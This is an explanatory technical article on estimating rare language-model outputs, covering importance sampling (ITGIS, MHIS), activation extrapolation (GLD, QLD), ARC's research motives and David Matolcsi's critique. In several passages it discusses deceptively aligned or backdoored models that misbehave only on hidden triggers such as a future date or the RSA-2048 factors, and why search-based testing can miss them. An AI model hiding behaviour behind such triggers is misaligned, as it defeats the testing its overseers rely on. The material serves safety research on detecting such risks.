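Wu and Hilton defined eight prompt distributions, each with a fixed prompt length and independently drawn tokens. Four resemble code: hexadecimal strings (*hex*), capitalized words run together as in variable names (*camel*), Python tokens that end with a colon (*colon*), and Python tokens that begin with "if" (*if*). The others are shouted fragments in capitals (*caps*), random English words (*english*), random Spanish words (*spanish*), and a list that pairs fixed letters with random words, such as "A for apple" (*icl*, for in-context learning). They developed their methods on the first four and held out the other four until the methods were final.

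For each distribution, the experiments used 256 target tokens picked at random from those with ground-truth probabilities between $10^{-9}$ and $10^{-5}$. Each method could make about $2^{16}$ (65,536) model calls per target. With that many calls, naive sampling produces the target at least once about half the time if its probability is $10^{-5}$, but only 0.7% of the time at $10^{-7}$ and almost never at $10^{-9}$.

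### Tilting each token separately

Independent Token Gradient Importance Sampling (ITGIS) keeps the positions independent and changes the token probabilities at each one. If $p_i(v)$ is the original probability of token $v$ at position $i$, the proposal distribution is

$$q_i(v) = \frac{p_i(v)\, e^{s_i(v)/\tau}}{\sum_u p_i(u)\, e^{s_i(u)/\tau}}$$

where $s_i(v)$ is a score for how much token $v$ at position $i$ raises the target's logit. The constant $\tau$ sets the proposal's sharpness: the smaller it is, the more the proposal favors high-scoring tokens. Wu and Hilton write it as $T$ and call it a temperature, but it is unrelated to the decoding temperature, which is 0 throughout.

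The scores come from gradients. The model receives each token as a row of 48,262 numbers, with a 1 at that token's place in the vocabulary and zeros elsewhere. The gradient gives the rate at which the target's logit changes with each number. The difference between the entries for two tokens at the same position roughly predicts how the logit would change if one replaced the other. One backward pass computes the entries for every token at every position, so the tester does not have to try each replacement separately.

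These predictions hold only near one particular prompt. ITGIS therefore averages the gradients over many prompts $x$ drawn from the proposal. With $M_t(x)$ for the logit of target $t$, the score is

$$s_i(v) = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim q}\!\left[\frac{\partial M_t(x)}{\partial x_{i,v}}\right]$$

This definition is circular, because the scores and the proposal depend on each other. ITGIS starts by drawing a batch of prompts from the original distribution, averages their gradients to get scores, and uses the scores to build a tilted distribution. It then draws the next batch from that distribution, updates the scores, and repeats. Each batch also gives an importance sampling estimate of the probability, and the final estimate is the average across batches.

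As an example, take a position with four possible tokens, where token D is rare but raises the target's logit strongly.

| Token | Original probability | Score | Proposal, $\tau = 2$ | Proposal, $\tau = 1$ | Proposal, $\tau = 0.5$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 0 | 42.2% | 25.9% | 1.5% |
| B | 30% | 1 | 41.8% | 42.2% | 6.8% |
| C | 19% | −1 | 9.7% | 3.6% | 0.1% |
| D | 1% | 4 | 6.2% | 28.3% | 91.6% |

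At $\tau = 0.5$, nearly every draw contains D, which helps if all triggers contain it. But some triggers may have A at this position. The proposal draws A about 33 times less often than the original distribution does, so the weight of each such trigger is multiplied by 33. With three such positions, the factor is about 35,000. Most runs then miss these triggers and give too low an estimate. A larger $\tau$ keeps the weights more even but finds fewer triggers. ARC points out that, for fixed scores, the formula for $q_i$ gives the best trade-off between a high average score and a distribution close to the original, with $\tau$ setting how strongly departures from the original are penalized.

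### Walking through the space of prompts

ITGIS can favor a token only for its average effect, without accounting for which other tokens appear with it. ARC gives the example of a target whose logit is high only when the last two tokens of the prompt are the same. If each of these positions has 100 equally likely tokens, 1% of prompts trigger the target. No token raises the logit more than any other on average, so accurate scores would leave the proposal identical to the original distribution.

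Chance differences in an early batch could make matters worse by pushing both positions toward one token. If that token reaches a probability of 90% at each position, 81% of the draws are triggers, so the search appears to be working. But the other 99 matching pairs, which account for 99% of the behavior's probability, together appear only about once in 10,000 draws. A batch of 1,000 draws misses all of them about 90% of the time, and its estimate is then about $10^{-4}$, a hundredth of the true value.

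Metropolis-Hastings Importance Sampling (MHIS) instead scores the prompt as a whole, using the target's logit itself:

$$q(x) = \frac{1}{Z}\, p(x)\, e^{M_t(x)/\tau}$$

All 100 matching pairs now have an equal share of the proposal. However, $Z$ is a sum over every possible prompt, so it can't be computed, and the distribution no longer splits into separate draws for each position. The Metropolis-Hastings algorithm avoids the problem by taking a random walk that in the long run visits each prompt $x$ with frequency $q(x)$. Each step works as follows.

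1. Choose a random position in the current prompt $x$ and compute the gradient of the target's logit there.
2. Draw a replacement token from a distribution that the gradient tilts toward tokens likely to raise the logit. This gives a candidate prompt $x'$.
3. Run the model on $x'$ and move there with probability
$$\min\!\left(1,\ \frac{q(x')\,\phi(x \mid x')}{q(x)\,\phi(x' \mid x)}\right)$$
where $\phi(x' \mid x)$ is the probability of proposing $x'$ from $x$. Otherwise stay at $x$ and count it again.

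$Z$ cancels because it appears in both $q(x')$ and $q(x)$. The $\phi$ terms correct for the gradient's influence on which candidates are proposed, so a poor gradient slows the walk but does not change the distribution it converges to. ARC based the replacement step on Greedy Coordinate Gradient, an algorithm that builds jailbreak prompts by swapping tokens one at a time.

The early part of the walk depends on where it began, so MHIS discards it as a burn-in period. Each later prompt $x_j$ has an importance weight of $Z e^{-M_t(x_j)/\tau}$, which still contains the unknown $Z$. The weights of all the prompts must average 1 in the long run, so dividing by their sum removes it:

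$$\hat P = \frac{\sum_j e^{-M_t(x_j)/\tau}\, C_j}{\sum_j e^{-M_t(x_j)/\tau}}$$

where $C_j$ is 1 if $x_j$ triggers the target and 0 if not. A formula of this type needs the walk to spend some time on ordinary prompts too. They have low target logits and therefore large weights, and they make up most of the denominator. If every recorded prompt were a trigger, the formula would return 1, however rare the behavior really was. For MHIS, a proposal that is too sharp can therefore produce a large overestimate.

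The walk also has difficulty moving between pairs of matching tokens. It changes one token at a time, so it must pass through a prompt where the tokens don't match and the logit is low. If the logit drops by $8\tau$ and the proposal terms are about equal, the walk accepts that step only about once in 3,000 tries. It could take all its steps near one kind of trigger. Running several walks from different starting points reduces this risk, but each walk needs its own burn-in.

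### Why the better method depends on model size

ARC reports that ITGIS did better on the smaller models and MHIS on the larger ones. It attributes this to larger models being harder to approximate by adding up separate contributions from each token, and more likely to respond to combinations of tokens. A one-layer model has limited ability to respond to such combinations, so average gradients describe it fairly well. ITGIS also draws its prompts independently, while successive prompts in an MHIS walk differ by at most one token, so they provide less new information per model call.

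Parulekar and Liu (2026) reran both methods on the same models and distributions in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*. The table gives the methods' average losses. Lower losses mean less error, and the loss used here penalizes overestimates and underestimates about equally.

| Distribution | ITGIS, 1 layer | MHIS, 1 layer | ITGIS, 4 layers | MHIS, 4 layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
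| *hex* | 539 | 118 | 1,520 | 309 |
| *camel* | 149 | 660 | 561 | 1,167 |
| *colon* | 279 | 127 | 768 | 152 |
| *if* | 212 | 363 | 615 | 119 |
| *caps* | 421 | 1,490 | 610 | 206 |
| *english* | 59 | 190 | 328 | 306 |
| *spanish* | 107 | 480 | 312 | 744 |
| *icl* | 38 | 219 | 940 | 39 |
| Average | 225 | 456 | 707 | 380 |

ITGIS has a lower loss than MHIS on six of the eight distributions in the one-layer model and on two in the four-layer model. In the two-layer model, the average losses are nearly equal, at 443 for ITGIS and 453 for MHIS. Between one and four layers, ITGIS's average loss triples while MHIS's falls by a sixth, so most of the reversal comes from ITGIS getting worse. This fits ARC's explanation, which attributes the reversal to the failure of the linear approximation.

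The lettered lists of *icl* show the largest change. ITGIS's loss rises 25-fold and MHIS's falls by more than four-fifths, perhaps because the four-layer model picks up the list's pattern and its choice of the next token then depends on how the earlier tokens fit together. But a tester could not have chosen a method for a new prompt distribution from the number of layers alone, since MHIS was better on *hex* and *colon* even with one layer, and ITGIS was better on *camel* and *spanish* even with four.

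The exact losses deserve little weight, because they depend heavily on the penalty that Parulekar and Liu chose for an estimate of zero. Under a second version of the loss, which penalizes underestimates more, the methods rank in the same order by average loss on the one- and four-layer models, but MHIS moves slightly ahead on the two-layer model. MHIS was also slower, taking a median of 132 seconds per estimate on the two-layer model, compared with 72 for ITGIS.

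### When the search finds no trigger

Both methods return exactly zero if none of their prompts triggers the target, which happened often. Wu and Hilton's measure of error is infinite for an estimate of zero, so before scoring they passed every estimate $x$ through a function $ax^c + b$, where $b$ turns each zero into a small positive number. They chose the constants to minimize the error against the ground truth for other target tokens. After this adjustment, the two importance sampling methods performed better than naive sampling and the methods that extrapolate from activations.

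Someone estimating a real risk has no ground truth to fit the constants to. Parulekar and Liu scored the raw estimates instead, and ITGIS and MHIS had the highest average losses of the four methods they compared, at all three model sizes. The original ranking therefore describes importance sampling combined with a correction that would not be available in practice. The ranking does show that the nonzero estimates were informative, but a user also needs to know how to interpret an estimate of zero.

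An estimate of zero is harder to interpret from importance sampling than from naive sampling. If $N$ independent draws from the proposal produce no hits, the $3/N$ bound from naive sampling limits only the behavior's probability under the proposal. The proposal may make some triggering prompts much rarer than they are under the original distribution, where their total probability could be well above $3/N$. Drawing some of the prompts from the original distribution would restore the usual bound, but with $N$ counting only those draws.

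ARC acknowledges that more advanced sampling methods might have beaten both of its own. They would still have to find triggers.

### The probability of a prompt

Computing an importance weight requires $p(x)$, the prompt's original probability, which nobody knows for the messages people send to a chatbot. An operator with a log of past requests can sample from the real distribution by picking entries at random, which is enough for naive sampling. But the log does not give the probability of a prompt that is not in it, and most of the prompts that the search constructs will not be in it.

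ARC suggests using a separate generative model as the source of prompts. If that model is a language model, it can compute the probability of any text, so the importance weights can again be calculated. Both methods would need changes, however. ITGIS is defined only for prompts whose tokens are drawn independently at each position. MHIS could keep its acceptance rule, but changing one token alters the probabilities of all later tokens, so every candidate would require another run of the prompt model. Evaluating all 48,262 possible replacements would be far too slow, so MHIS would need a faster way to draw candidates.

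The result would also describe the prompts that the prompt model generates rather than those that users write. LeBrun and colleagues found that the language models they tested assigned too little probability to rare, well-formed sentences. If the prompt model has the same fault and the triggers are such sentences, the estimate will be too low even if the search finds all of them.

### Red-teaming and adversarial training

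Red-teaming is the established practice of searching for inputs that make a model misbehave. Wu and Hilton observe that any red-teaming method can be used for importance sampling as long as the tester can compute the weights. This condition is hard to meet because the tester must know the probability that the method would have produced each prompt. A person who writes attack prompts by hand can't calculate that probability. Greedy Coordinate Gradient doesn't provide it either, because it swaps tokens to find a single prompt that works. MHIS had to turn those swaps into random steps with known probabilities.

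An estimate could also be a training target. If a developer can measure the probability of a bad output, it seems natural to adjust the model's parameters $\theta$ until the measurement falls. Whether a token comes out on top is a yes-or-no matter with no useful gradient, so suppose that the developer replaces it with $f_\theta(x)$, the probability that the model gives the target token at temperature 1. The gradient of the importance sampling estimate is then

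$$\nabla_\theta \hat P = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{j=1}^{N} \frac{p(x_j)}{q(x_j)}\, \nabla_\theta f_\theta(x_j)$$

Following this gradient downhill means sampling prompts that tend to produce the bad output and training the model not to produce it on them. Developers already do this in adversarial training, and ARC concludes that optimizing against an importance sampling estimate is essentially the same thing. The main difference is the weight in the formula, which concentrates training on triggers that are likely to occur rather than those the search happened to find.

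Training of this kind can also make the estimate unreliable. The estimate drops to zero once the search stops finding triggers, which could mean that the model no longer has any or that the remaining ones are harder to find. In *Low probability estimation*, a talk on this work, Hilton (2025) gives the example of a deceptively aligned model that behaves normally until it detects that the year is 2032. If hints of a later date gradually raise the logit of the bad output, gradients may lead the search to the trigger. But if the model reacts only to evidence it finds fully convincing, the search can't distinguish a prompt that comes close from any other.

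### Where search is hopeless

ARC's extreme example is a model that outputs the SHA-256 hash of its input. SHA-256 is a standard cryptographic function that converts any input into 256 bits. It is designed to make finding an input for a given output not much faster than trying inputs one by one. An importance sampling method would never find a trigger, so it would always return zero. But if the outputs behave like random bits, the probability of a particular hash is $2^{-256}$, or about $9 \times 10^{-78}$, which can be calculated without any search.

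In a milder version, the target behavior is a hash that begins with 30 zero bits. Its probability is $2^{-30}$, or about $9 \times 10^{-10}$, which is just below the test bed's range. A search with $2^{16}$ model calls has about a 0.006% chance of finding a trigger. Gradients and carefully chosen token replacements do not improve these odds, because changing one token scrambles the whole hash, so the neighbors of a near miss are no better than random prompts.

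How accurate the easy answer is depends on how many prompts produce the behavior. With $2^{40}$ equally likely prompts, about a thousand should produce a hash with 30 leading zeros, and the true share will typically be within a few percent of $2^{-30}$. The true probability of one particular 256-bit hash is almost certainly zero, because it is very unlikely that any of the prompts produces it. In that case, $2^{-256}$ is only the average probability over all possible hashes.

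*Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks*, an earlier theoretical post from the Alignment Research Center, looks for estimation strategies that, like the one in the hash example, do not require finding an input on which the model behaves badly. These strategies rely on an assumption instead. For the hash, the assumption is that the output bits are unrelated to the prompts, which would be false if someone had trained the model to print a chosen hash in response to a secret phrase. That phrase might appear far more often than once in $2^{256}$ prompts, and a calculation that treats the output as random would not account for it.

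## Extrapolating from a model's activations

Importance sampling returns zero unless it finds a prompt that triggers the behavior. Wu and Hilton also tested two methods that don't need such a prompt, an approach they call activation extrapolation. Both methods run the model only on ordinary prompts, fit a probability distribution to its activations or logits, and calculate how much of that distribution lies where the target token would have the highest logit.

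The last step of a transformer's computation makes extrapolation possible. For each prompt, the models in the test bed compute a final activation $v$, a vector of 512 numbers, and multiply it by a fixed matrix to get the 48,262 logits. The model outputs the target token when the target's logit is higher than each of the other 48,261. The activations that meet this condition form a region of the 512-dimensional space called the acceptance region. A tester who has the matrix knows exactly where the region is, even if none of the recorded activations lie inside it. The tester still has to estimate how often a random prompt's activation lands there.

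### A Gaussian baseline

Gaussian Logit Difference (GLD), the simpler of the two methods, reduces each prompt to a single number, the gap between the target's logit and the highest logit:

$$\Delta_t(x) = M_t(x) - \max_i M_i(x)$$

The gap is zero when the target has the highest logit and negative otherwise. GLD records the gap for 65,536 random prompts and fits a Gaussian using its mean and standard deviation. The estimate is the probability that a variable with this distribution is zero or higher.

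If the mean is −15 and the standard deviation is 2.5, zero is six standard deviations above the mean and the Gaussian estimate is $1.0 \times 10^{-9}$. A logistic distribution with the same mean and standard deviation is also bell-shaped but has thicker tails, and it gives $1.9 \times 10^{-5}$, about 19,000 times as much. Even in the logistic case, 65,536 prompts would contain only about one trigger on average, so it would be hard to tell from them which curve is right. The gap can't be exactly Gaussian, because it never rises above zero.

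Wu and Hilton intended GLD as a baseline and gave it some help. Instead of the exact Gaussian tail they used

$$\exp\!\left(-\left(\frac{a\mu}{\sigma+\epsilon}\right)^2 + b\right) + c$$

where $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the gap. They chose the other four constants to fit the known probabilities of the target tokens.

### Quadratic Logit Decomposition

Quadratic Logit Decomposition (QLD) uses the whole activation and does not assume a Gaussian distribution. It splits each activation into two parts and recombines the parts from different prompts as if they were independent, so $n$ real activations yield $n^2$ synthetic ones.

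1. Run the model on $n$ random prompts and record the final activations. Compute their mean $\mu$, now a vector, and their covariance matrix $\Sigma$, which describes how much each coordinate varies and how the coordinates vary together.
2. Whiten the activations by computing $u = A^{-1}(v - \mu)$, where $A$ is a matrix for which $AA^\top = \Sigma$. The whitened activations have a variance of 1 in every direction, and their components along perpendicular directions are uncorrelated.
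3. Choose a direction in the whitened space, given by a vector $d$ of length 1.
4. Split each $u$ into $a = dd^\top u$, the part along $d$, and $b = u - a$, which contains everything else.
5. Add every $a$ to every $b$ and report the share of the sums that lie in the acceptance region $S$:

$$\hat P = \frac{1}{n^2}\,\Big|\big\{(i,j) : a^{(i)} + b^{(j)} \in S\big\}\Big|$$

With $n = 65{,}536$ there are about 4.3 billion sums, but the program does not have to check each one. The acceptance region is convex, so a straight line between any two of its points stays inside it. For a given $b$, the values of $a$ that reach the region form a single interval. The program calculates this interval for each $b$ and uses a sorted list of the $a$ parts to count how many fall within it. Nearly all the compute goes into running the model on the 65,536 prompts. The same activations can be reused for every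 target token, whereas the importance sampling methods need new samples for each one.

Suppose that the model outputs the target only when $a$ and $b$ both have unusual values, each of which occurs in 1 prompt in 1,000. If $a$ and $b$ are independent, the target's probability is $10^{-6}$. A sample of 65,536 activations will contain about 66 suitable values of $a$ and about 66 of $b$, but it has only a 6% chance of containing a prompt with both. Pairing every $a$ with every $b$ gives 4.3 billion pairs, of which about 4,300 have both unusual values, a share of $10^{-6}$.

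Those hits carry less information than 4,300 independent ones because they all reuse the same 66 or so values of each part. The relative standard error is about 17.5%, compared with 1.5% for 4,300 independent hits. Naive sampling would still need about 33 million prompts to reach 17.5%, or 500 times as many as QLD.

### When the parts are dependent

Whitening makes the two parts uncorrelated, but Parulekar and Liu point out that uncorrelated parts can still be dependent. In the example, QLD uses only how often each part has a suitable value, so its estimate is $10^{-6}$ no matter how often the two values occur together.

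| Share of prompts with a suitable $a$ that also have a suitable $b$ | True probability | QLD's estimate of $10^{-6}$ is |
|---|---|---|
| All | $10^{-3}$ | 1,000 times too low |
| 1 in 10 | $10^{-4}$ | 100 times too low |
| 1 in 1,000 (independent) | $10^{-6}$ | correct |
| 1 in 100,000 | $10^{-8}$ | 100 times too high |
| None | 0 | a false alarm |

The two parts can be strongly dependent even when they are uncorrelated. Suppose that both parts vary widely in an unusual 1% of prompts. In these prompts, each part has a suitable value 10% of the time, independently of the other, and in all other prompts neither ever does. Each suitable value then occurs in 1 prompt in 1,000 overall, but the two occur together in 1 prompt in 10,000, rather than the 1 in 1,000,000 expected if the parts were independent overall. If both parts average zero in each kind of prompt, their correlation is zero, so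 whitening does not remove the dependence.

A tester would notice this error, because the 65,536 real activations would include six or seven hits when the estimate implies almost none. A tester would likely miss an overestimate, because the real sample will probably contain no hits whether the probability is $10^{-6}$ or $10^{-8}$. Parulekar and Liu found that QLD tends to overestimate in practice, most of all for the rarest tokens.

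More samples reduce QLD's random error but not the error from assuming independence. When Wu and Hilton ran QLD with many more than 65,536 samples, its accuracy improved and then leveled off, still below that of importance sampling. They conclude that this assumption limits QLD's accuracy.

### Choosing the direction

Even if the parts are independent, recombining them helps only when both affect the outcome. If $a$ alone decides whether the target wins, $n$ samples contain only $n$ values of $a$, and pairing them with different $b$ parts adds nothing. Wu and Hilton work this out for two independent Gaussian parts with a variance of 1, where the target wins if $\alpha a + \beta b$ exceeds a threshold and $\alpha^2 + \beta^2 = 1$. To find hits reliably for a target of probability $p$, QLD then needs roughly

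$$n \approx p^{-1/(\alpha+\beta)^2}$$

samples. For $p = 10^{-9}$ this is about 32,000 when the weights are equal, 100,000 when one weight is twice the other, and a billion when one of them is zero.

A random direction would do badly, because $a$ covers one dimension and $b$ covers the other 511. The chosen direction has to influence the outcome far more than an average one. If every dimension mattered equally, $\alpha$ would be about 0.04, and estimating a probability of $10^{-9}$ would take about 190 million samples.

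QLD uses the direction of the shortest whitened vector in the acceptance region, which is the point of the region closest to the average activation. If the whitened activations were Gaussian, this would be the most likely activation that produces the target. To find it, the program starts from an arbitrary point, picks a random token whose logit is higher than the target's, and moves to the nearest point where the two logits are equal. It repeats this until the target has the highest logit. It then shortens the vector by 1% and continues, and after at least 200 steps it returns a vector for which the target has the highest logit.

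Wu and Hilton chose this direction after trying several, so it isn't guaranteed to balance the two parts. With only one competing token, the shortest vector would be perpendicular to the boundary, so $a$ alone would decide the outcome and QLD would do no better than naive sampling. Any gain has to come from the many other competing tokens, whose logits also depend on $b$.

### How the four methods compare

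Wu and Hilton scored all four methods with a loss equal to $p/q - \ln(p/q) - 1$, where $p$ is the true probability and $q$ the estimate. The loss is 0 for a perfect estimate, 1.4 for one ten times too high, and 6.7 for one ten times too low. They also scored the best single estimate for all tokens in a prompt distribution. This constant stands in for naive sampling, which almost never produces outputs this rare. The table gives average losses over the eight prompt distributions. Its last column is the root-mean-square error on a logarithmic scale, converted into a factor.

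| Method | 1 layer | 2 layers | 4 layers | Typical error, 4 layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best constant | 2.49 | 2.59 | 2.62 | 14-fold |
| GLD | 2.36 | 2.50 | 2.48 | 12-fold |
| QLD | 1.70 | 2.09 | 2.16 | 9-fold |
| ITGIS | 1.37 | 1.70 | 1.92 | 7-fold |
| MHIS | 1.55 | 1.65 | 1.48 | 5-fold |

Both importance sampling methods have lower average losses than QLD at every model size. QLD beats at least one of them on ten of the 24 combinations of model and prompt distribution, but it beats both only on Spanish words in the one-layer model. QLD beats the constant on all 24 combinations. GLD is only slightly better than the constant, and is worse on two combinations.

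QLD's advantage over the constant shrinks from 32% of the loss in the one-layer model to 18% in the four-layer model. This suggests that the advantage may shrink further in larger models, though three small models are weak evidence for a trend. QLD's ranking below the importance sampling methods depends on Wu and Hilton's correction for estimates of zero, which Parulekar and Liu left out.

### Why pursue a method that lost

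The Alignment Research Center (ARC) wants estimates that do not depend on finding a trigger, and QLD was an early attempt. The underlying principle is the presumption of independence, under which an estimator multiplies the probabilities of separate conditions by default and corrects the result if it finds evidence that they are related. In ARC's example, a detector flags an action only if the action scores too high in 20 respects at once. If each high score has a probability of 1 in 100, the first estimate is $10^{-40}$, which is too small to confirm by sampling.

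ARC uses logical formulas to show how the corrections work. A clause such as "x or y or z" is true for seven of the eight ways to set its variables. Two such clauses with no variables in common are both true with probability 49/64, or 76.6%. If they share one variable, the probability rises to 78.1%, because setting that variable to true satisfies both. Noticing the shared variable is enough to correct the estimate, without trying any settings. ARC hopes to find and use the corresponding structure in neural networks.

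The estimates might be useful even if they are inaccurate. ARC argues that a catastrophic action is too complicated for a model to take by accident. A model that is waiting for an opportunity to cause a catastrophe would occasionally mistake a test for a real opportunity, so its probability of catastrophe would be much higher than a harmless model's. An estimate that is wrong by a large factor could still distinguish the two models. Red-teaming would not distinguish them if the mistakes were too rare to find.

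ARC's other reason is that adversarial training needs triggers, whereas a developer could train a model to lower an estimate based on activations even if nobody has found one. In the simplest version that ARC describes, the method treats each layer's activations as Gaussian and calculates their mean and covariance from those of the layer before. A red team chooses the mean and covariance of the inputs to maximize the estimated probability of catastrophe, and the developer trains the model to reduce it. QLD would need some changes before it could be used this way, because its estimate is a count, which has no useful gradient.

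ARC also describes two basic flaws in modeling activations layer by layer. One is that the calculation discards information about how each activation was computed. Suppose one layer computes a complicated yes-or-no function of the input, and the next layer computes it again and checks that the answers agree. They always do, but a calculation that can't model the function treats the two answers as independent coin flips and estimates that they agree half the time.

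The other flaw concerns combinations of activations that no input can produce. If the fitted distribution includes them, the estimate may count failures that cannot happen. QLD has this problem, since nothing ensures that its recombined activations correspond to real prompts. But if the distribution includes only activations that some input produces, it can give a catastrophe a positive probability only if one of those inputs triggers it. Constructing such a distribution would in effect require solving the search problem that the method was supposed to avoid.

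### Matolcsi's objections

David Matolcsi, who worked on this research at ARC, later published several objections to it. One is that analyzing a model may not reveal which properties of prompts tend to occur together, because that depends on what people write. Suppose a model misbehaves only on prompts that are extremely untrue, extremely unnecessary and extremely unkind, and that each property appears in 2 of 10,000 sampled prompts. Multiplying the three rates gives $8 \times 10^{-12}$, but if the properties tend to occur together, the true probability could be as high as $2 \times 10^{-4}$.

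The Alignment Research Center (ARC) holds that an estimate only has to reflect the input distribution as well as the model itself does. If the model has information that it will one day receive an input on which it would act catastrophically, the estimate has to include that information. Matolcsi finds this standard unclear even after a year at ARC. A model probably has no information about how often it will misbehave by accident, so an estimate that met the standard would not tell an operator the rate. A scheming model might have its own estimate of when an opportunity will come, but he considers extracting that estimate a different problem, which these methods do not help with.

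He also doubts that anyone can do the calculation for realistic behavior. His example is estimating how often ChatGPT, given ten random dictionary words as a prompt, would write a reply of at least 100 words that ends in a death threat. Countless stories could lead to that ending. If the model can also search the web, the probability depends on what it finds.

These objections are weaker if a developer uses the estimate only as a number to push down in training. Matolcsi thinks this use is promising and would like to see it tried with much simpler tools. Someone would still have to construct distributions of realistic prompts on which misbehavior is fairly likely, without knowing a single example. The estimate would also have to be reliable enough that training couldn't lower it without removing the behavior.

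A model could also misbehave only on a trigger that nobody can construct in advance. Matolcsi repeats an example from Paul Christiano, ARC's founder, in which a model behaves well until it sees the prime factors of RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that nobody has publicly factored. A random guess at one of the factors has less than a $10^{-300}$ chance of being right. The probability of catastrophe would therefore be negligible on any distribution the testers could write, even if they estimated it perfectly, but the factors may become public one day and trigger the model. ARC acknowledges this problem too, and has no worked-out solution.

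The closest thing to a reply to Matolcsi's critique is the Alignment Research Center's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (2026), which gives one researcher's personal view. It describes the critique as older than much of the current agenda but does not answer it point by point. For real prompts, it proposes learning the input distribution from samples while still analyzing the model through its weights. Its reasoning is that training may have shaped the model to look safe to a tester, but no such process has shaped real-world prompts.

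This is only a partial answer. If the unknown is the mean of a simple Gaussian, a modest number of samples is enough to estimate it accurately. Matolcsi's example of three properties is harder, because the combination that matters may not appear in the samples, in which case the estimate depends on assumptions about how such properties occur together. According to the post, ARC has spent very little time on concrete versions of this problem and does not yet fully understand a single nontrivial example of finding structure in a network and using it to improve an estimate.

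### Random networks

Hilton recounts that after the experiments with language models, the group turned to simpler networks with random weights. The Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling* (2025) sets out the conjecture behind this work, the matching sampling principle. According to this conjecture, for any type of network there is a "mechanistic" algorithm that, given a short explanation of the network's structure, estimates the average output at least as accurately as sampling with the same compute.

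ARC has no formal definition of "mechanistic", but informally it means that the algorithm never assumes untested inputs behave like tested ones. Suppose a program accepts any string of $n$ bits and returns 1 for all 100 strings tested. Sampling estimates the average output as 1. A mechanistic algorithm that starts from an estimate of 0 and has no explanation for the pattern gives $100/2^n$, because it counts only the strings it has checked. QLD is not mechanistic by this standard, because it relies on sampled activations to represent the rest.

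One of the first results concerned random half-spaces. A half-space is everything on one side of a flat boundary, and the task is to estimate how much of space lies in many half-spaces at once. QLD's acceptance region has this form, with one boundary for each competing token. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) reported an algorithm that competes with sampling when the boundaries are random, and extended its methods to random logical formulas and a problem about random matrices. *Mechanistic estimation for expectations of random products* describes this work in more detail. ARC had no general solution for boundaries drawn from an uneven distribution or learned in training, as a language model's boundaries are.

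The main result so far concerns multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), networks that alternate matrix multiplications with a simple function applied to each number separately. Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, start from the weights of one particular random network and estimate its average output over Gaussian inputs without running it. (This is Wilson Wu; Hilton's co-author on the earlier paper was Gabriel Wu.)

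A method called cumulant propagation describes the activations at each layer by summary statistics called cumulants. The first-order cumulants are the means, the second-order ones are the variances and covariances, and the higher-order ones measure departures from a Gaussian distribution. The algorithm starts with the known cumulants of the input and computes the cumulants of each layer in turn. It uses straightforward algebra for matrix multiplications and a series approximation for activation functions.

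For example, suppose a neuron's input is Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1, and its activation function is ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. Integration gives the output's mean as 0.40 and its variance as 0.34. The weights of the next layer determine how the means and covariances of many such neurons combine, and the calculation continues through the later layers. Tracking higher-order statistics makes the result more accurate in wide networks, but takes more computation.

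Wu and colleagues prove that, for a fixed number of layers and a sufficiently small error, their best algorithm is more efficient than sampling by a factor proportional to the network's width (the number of neurons in each layer). The proof covers polynomial activation functions, and the experiments use ReLU. In networks of width 256, the best versions were about 1,000 times as efficient as sampling when there were two hidden layers and 10 to 100 times as efficient when there were four. With eight hidden layers, they became less efficient than sampling once they tracked fourth-order cumulants.

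These comparisons count arithmetic operations. In practice, the algorithms often take longer to run than sampling because nobody has seriously optimized them for the hardware, according to the Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* (2026).

Wu and colleagues also tested rare events. They replaced the last activation function with one that outputs 1 if its input exceeds 3 and 0 otherwise, so that the average output is a probability. Their algorithm estimated probabilities near $2 \times 10^{-6}$ with a relative error below 30%, using about as many operations as 5,695 samples. Naive sampling would need about 6 million samples for that accuracy. The algorithm outperformed the other methods they tried down to probabilities of about $2 \times 10^{-8}$.

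### The gap to trained language models

The theorem concerns the average error over random weights, so it does not guarantee a good estimate for any particular network. In a wide random network, a large value usually arises because many small contributions add up, and a few cumulants describe this well. But training can create a specific response to a specific pattern, such as a secret phrase that triggers a behavior. The Alignment Research Center warned in 2024 that treating a trained network as a random one would give a terrible estimate of the probability that it causes a catastrophe.

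The difficulty appears even in small networks. In 2025 the Alignment Research Center reported partial progress on MLPs with one very wide hidden layer, where training sets only the output weights. The center did not expect cumulant propagation to work on these networks, because the algorithm leaves out the high-order cumulants, which training can make the largest.

Wu and colleagues also used their estimates to train a network of width 8 to imitate a random one of width 16, by reducing the estimated difference between them. This worked, but slightly less efficiently than ordinary training on samples. They suggest that the estimates may lose accuracy as the network's weights stop being random.

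A language model differs from these networks in other ways. Its prompts are text, and nobody has an exact formula for the distribution of text like the one for Gaussian inputs. It uses attention, which combines information from different positions in the text. When it writes a long reply, it applies the same weights for every token. ARC expects random recurrent networks, which also reuse their weights, to be much harder than MLPs.

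For trained networks, the Alignment Research Center proposes giving the estimator "advice" about which departures from a Gaussian distribution to track, and updating this advice at every step of training. Someone would have to record the advice during training, so it would not help a tester who has only the finished weights. The 2026 post presents the proposal as a plan for further research and reports no estimates for a trained language model.

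## Splitting a rare event into likelier steps, and scoring the estimates

A rare event is easier to estimate if a tester can measure how close an ordinary sample comes to it. Multilevel splitting, which Kahn and Harris published in 1951 for problems about particle transmission, uses such a measure to break one tiny probability into several moderate ones. Let $s(x)$ be a score that rises as a sample $x$ gets closer to the event, and suppose that the event occurs when $s(x) \ge 0$. For any rising levels $L_1 < L_2 < \dots < L_K = 0$, with $L_0 = -\infty$,

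$$\Pr[s(x) \ge 0] = \prod_{k=1}^{K} \Pr[\,s(x) \ge L_k \mid s(x) \ge L_{k-1}\,]$$

If there are six levels, and one in ten of the samples that reach each level also reaches the next, the probability is $0.1^6 = 10^{-6}$.

Estimating the later factors requires samples that have already passed a high level. Random draws almost never produce such samples, so the algorithm generates them from earlier ones.

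1. Draw $N$ samples from the original distribution and score them.
2. Set the next level at the score that the top tenth reach, and discard the rest.
3. Copy the survivors at random until there are $N$ samples again.
4. Move each copy by a random walk, using the Metropolis-Hastings rule with the original distribution as its target and rejecting every step that falls below the current level.
5. Score the moved copies and return to step 2. Once at least a tenth of them score zero or higher, set the last level at zero and multiply the shares that passed each level.

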